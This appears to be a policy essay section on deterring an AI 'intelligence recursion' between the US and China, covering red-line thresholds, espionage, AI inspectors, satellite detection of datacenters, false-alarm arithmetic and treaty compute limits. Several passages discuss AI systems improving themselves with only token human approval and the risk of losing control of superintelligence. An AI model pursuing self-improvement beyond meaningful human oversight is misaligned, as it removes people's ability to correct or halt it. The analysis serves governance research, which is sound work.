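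This gives some support to the recursion line, because if humans remain necessary for judgment, a laboratory that relies on them is meaningfully different from one that no longer needs them. But the difference may not last long. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

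The word "fully" also creates a loophole, because a company could keep one person in the process. A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, which Field and colleagues cite, says that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Suppose 10,000 AIs each propose one experiment a day and a single employee has to approve them all in an eight-hour shift. The employee would have less than three seconds for each. The research would technically not be fully autonomous, but a rival would have good reason to treat it as a recursion.

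A numerical threshold might make the trigger less vague. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra explains, defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI plausibly explains the increase. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

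METR had a similar disagreement with Anthropic about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These disputes are about written thresholds, and the people arguing over them had far better information than a foreign government is likely to get. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

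On a more favorable reading, "imminently" and "already" are close enough that a rival who only wanted a rough idea of how far Anthropic had gone would learn a good deal from either. A threshold on a continuum can still be useful, as speed limits are. But drivers can check a speedometer, and the penalty for speeding is far milder than sabotage. Because sabotage could lead to war, an error of a few months in judging the threshold matters much more.

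"Fully autonomous" is therefore best understood as the end point of a gradual increase in automation. The extreme case, thousands of AIs with no human involvement, is clear enough to serve as a warning. But a rival would most want to act in the months before that, when the situation is still too unclear to serve as one.

### What governments have said

If a recursion is a red line, companies in both the United States and China have said they mean to approach or cross it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in China, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

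As of late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly adopted, rejected or answered such a line. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did agree, at a summit in Washington in September, to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They planned to discuss how to notify each other about AI incidents but reached no binding agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", which is compatible with a ban on recursion but much weaker than one.

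The vocabulary may even have become less precise. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If that usage spread, "a project to build superintelligence" could describe almost any AI project, and nobody could tell from a threat against such projects what to avoid.

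The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterward Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement limits how armed forces use AI but not how companies develop it.

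A few days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that the article didn't call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change in policy. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had responded to calls for slower development from the heads of several American AI companies by warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

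Public silence differs from strategic ambiguity. China knows that the United States would regard an invasion of Taiwan as a grave matter, though it may not know how the United States would respond. Neither government has said anything in public that would give an AI company planning a recursion a comparable reason to expect a foreign state to try to stop it, though the two governments may have exchanged warnings in private.

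## How could a rival tell such a project from ordinary AI work?

From the outside, a datacenter running an intelligence recursion might look just like one answering customers' questions, because both draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. A rival would have to find out what the computers were doing, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to do that.

### Spies, inspectors and machines

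A rival could use espionage, which doesn't require anyone's permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be easy at most AI companies, where a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would let spies in. Researchers' messages could reveal things that photographs of a building can't, such as whether people still choose which experiments to run.

Inspections would give states a source of information besides spying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to confirm that none was hiding missile deployments. The precedent isn't encouraging, because the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. Aircraft also can't photograph a training run, so an AI version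 would have to let foreign inspectors into data centers.

Human inspectors would remember the code they read, so companies would fear for their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest AI inspectors, which would analyze code and commands on site and send out only a "compliance verdict". They call the idea speculative. The host would have to trust that the inspector wasn't spying, and the rival would have to trust that the host hadn't tampered with it. An AI inspector would also need a written rule to apply. It could check whether a facility kept to a limit on autonomous research, but it couldn't check whether Moscow found the facility intolerable, which can be enough to make a project destabilizing.

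Of these methods, only espionage appears to be in use between the United States and China in 2026. The September summit statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but not for inspections. Through such a channel, each government learns only what the other chooses to report. In mid-November the two governments were still developing it and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

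The AI inspectors don't seem to exist yet either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) describes the methods for checking what chips are doing as proposed but unfinished. The nearest thing to an inspection is METR's review of Anthropic, which had the company's consent and gave no access to foreign governments.

### Why the outside signs mislead

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold described four difficulties in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). One is that the things states can count most easily, such as chips and datacenters, are poor proxies for progress, because a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much as hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing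 R1, a model developed with far less money and infrastructure than leading American models required.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence project could do without them. R1 brought DeepSeek closer to the leading American labs but not ahead of them. Thousands of AI systems doing research would need chips to run on, and more chips for their experiments. Having few chips is therefore some evidence that a country has no such project, but having many says little about whether it does.

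Even finding the chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude that satellites reliably spot datacenters with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That many chips draw about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment stands out because it is unusually large for the building. One automated classifier they cite found every datacenter in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. If owners try to hide their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues are too confident when they write that satellite imagery can easily detect undeclared datacenters.

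Arnold also points out that at least a dozen laboratories in the United States develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and an intelligence service would have to watch them all. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can keep a closer watch on its own people. For now, the number of laboratories is probably less of a problem than it sounds. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large datacenters, which limits how many projects a rival would have to watch. That number would grow if dangerous AI came to need less computing power.

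A spy who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can often steal its methods too, and the victim can't easily know which the spy came for. Arnold expects states to respond to such spying with secrecy, counterespionage and perhaps disinformation that makes them seem less advanced than they are. A state that fears sabotage has a particular reason to hide its progress, so the threat of sabotage could make it harder for rivals to get the information that the threat depends on.

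Arnold's remaining worry is speed, since a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what had happened.

### How often would an alarm be right?

A rival could mistake ordinary AI work for a destabilizing project, or fail to notice a real one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage what they believe is a superintelligence project, but China is only building a national cloud computing service. In his example of a missed threat, they overlook a powerful new model architecture and China reaches superintelligence first.

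Some invented numbers show how common false alarms could be. Suppose an intelligence service watches 20 projects, of which one is destabilizing. It catches that one 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags each of the other 19 projects 10 percent of the time. It should then expect

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true alarms and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones

Only about a third of the alarms, on average 0.9 out of 2.8, would be right. The service judges each project correctly 90 percent of the time, but harmless projects are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 19 harmless projects is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86 percent.

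Rehman and his RAND colleagues warned in 2025 that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks. Mazarr, a co-author, quotes their prediction that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A government that suspected a rival of running a destabilizing project could respond by spying harder or asking for an explanation instead of attacking. If only a third of its suspicions were right, it would be wise to do no more than that.

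Most of the service's alarms would be false, but a second check by inspectors could make the confirmed alarms usually right, if the country being inspected let them in. Suppose inspectors examined every project the service had flagged, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes. On average, they would confirm 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 true alarms and 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 false ones, so 81 percent of the confirmed alarms would be right. However, the chance of missing the destabilizing project would rise from 10 to 19 percent, and the improvement would be smaller if the inspectors saw the same misleading evidence as the spies.

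### Can a threat get the inspectors in?

Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, objects that the plan for obtaining inspections is circular. A state is supposed to obtain them by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses a line, but without inspections it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things it can already identify, such as AI projects that aren't destabilizing or assets unrelated to AI. Other states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Abecassis adds that any openness extracted by force would need the closest scrutiny.

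The argument isn't entirely circular, because a threat can work even when monitoring is bad. In the example above, the owner of a harmless project faces a one-in-ten chance that a foreign service will flag it. If a flag could lead to sabotage, the owner has a reason to invite inspectors because the spies make so many mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on similar reasoning when they call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They argue that states won't rush to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could give them one.

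This reply works best for owners with little to hide. The developer of a destabilizing project would refuse, but so would some harmless companies that feared theft, so a refusal would not prove much. Abecassis's objection therefore still applies to the projects that matter most. A rival could treat every refusal as an admission of guilt, but it would then be attacking on weak evidence.

### How much warning would there be?

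Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years. They describe Abecassis as worried about one that takes "days to weeks", although his essay gives no figure. Arnold cites a faster possibility, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days.

IAPS leans toward the longer estimates. AI progress has been fairly steady, so a sudden jump would be surprising, and a recursion that took months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage, so China would have less to preempt.

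But even months may be less time than they seem. If a rival took three months to notice a recursion with a tenfold speedup, confirm it and decide what to do, the project would already have made as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Climbing the escalation ladder would take more time, because each step works as a warning only if the other side has time to understand it and stop.

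The rival might also have to attack more than once. Abecassis writes that in the tabletop exercises he has encountered, covert sabotage slowed AI projects, but no combination of spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited.

A government with excellent spies could still dismiss their reports of a destabilizing project if it doubts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to have this doubt, though a recent *Qiushi* article about an intelligence explosion suggests that at least some people in China take the possibility seriously.

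Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any superintelligence race dangerous. Even without MAIM, a frightened government could attack too early, and they argue that escalation ladders and verification would make this less likely.

They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a government's response to a false alarm depends partly on what it has prepared to do. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects, and a state with those weapons ready can act on a false report much faster than one without them. The reply is fairly strong for a version of MAIM that includes inspections, but much weaker for one that depends on espionage alone, which is roughly what is possible in 2026.

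### Lines that are easier to measure

Abecassis would rather set the trigger earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters. A rival could then count physical things instead of judging what a project was for. Fabrication is particularly easy to watch because so few companies do it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they use.

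Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since an early line stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones. A line drawn at chip fabrication would also not cover chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide and estimate that roughly a million of them would be hard to trace to any owner.

Abecassis and three MIRI colleagues later drafted a treaty with numerical limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale.

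The draft would also allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its peak speed, then n chips reach the banned amount of training in

10²⁴ / (5 × 10¹⁴ × n) = 2 × 10⁹ / n seconds

Sixteen chips would take about four years, and a thousand would take 23 days. A site with a thousand chips is a tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, so the treaty couldn't depend on satellites. It would need chip tracking and inspectors, who would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

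Under a treaty, states would agree to inspections, which avoids Abecassis's circularity objection, but they would first have to want the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one doesn't exist. They say a treaty would mean giving up some beneficial AI and the American lead, might expose sensitive information, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It would also open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk would be lower than on the current course.

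Numerical limits still require some judgment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of computing power, with limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a dangerous model needs, as Arnold illustrated with DeepSeek. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. Somebody would then have to decide whether particular research led toward superintelligence, which is much harder than counting chips.

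### Doing without a trigger

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, so neither would have to decide when to attack. Under his plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States would also learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, invest enough not to fall decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks. The United States could still misread a Chinese project, but the mistake would be less likely to start a war.

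In return, Mazarr gives up the threat of stopping a recursion by force. That makes sense if superintelligence arrives in many small steps, as he expects, but he acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change how both governments see the danger. His plan also has an internal tension, because he wants the United States to see as much of China's AI work as it can while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other, and the fears the plan is meant to calm could grow.

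Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, requires even less judgment about a rival's project. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defenses against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It would need to keep up with the military capabilities that came out of a Chinese datacenter, but wouldn't have to decide whether the datacenter was destabilizing. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant neither to win the AI race nor to limit its pace. The race could continue at full speed, and defenses against Chinese weapons might be of little use if China lost control of a superintelligence.
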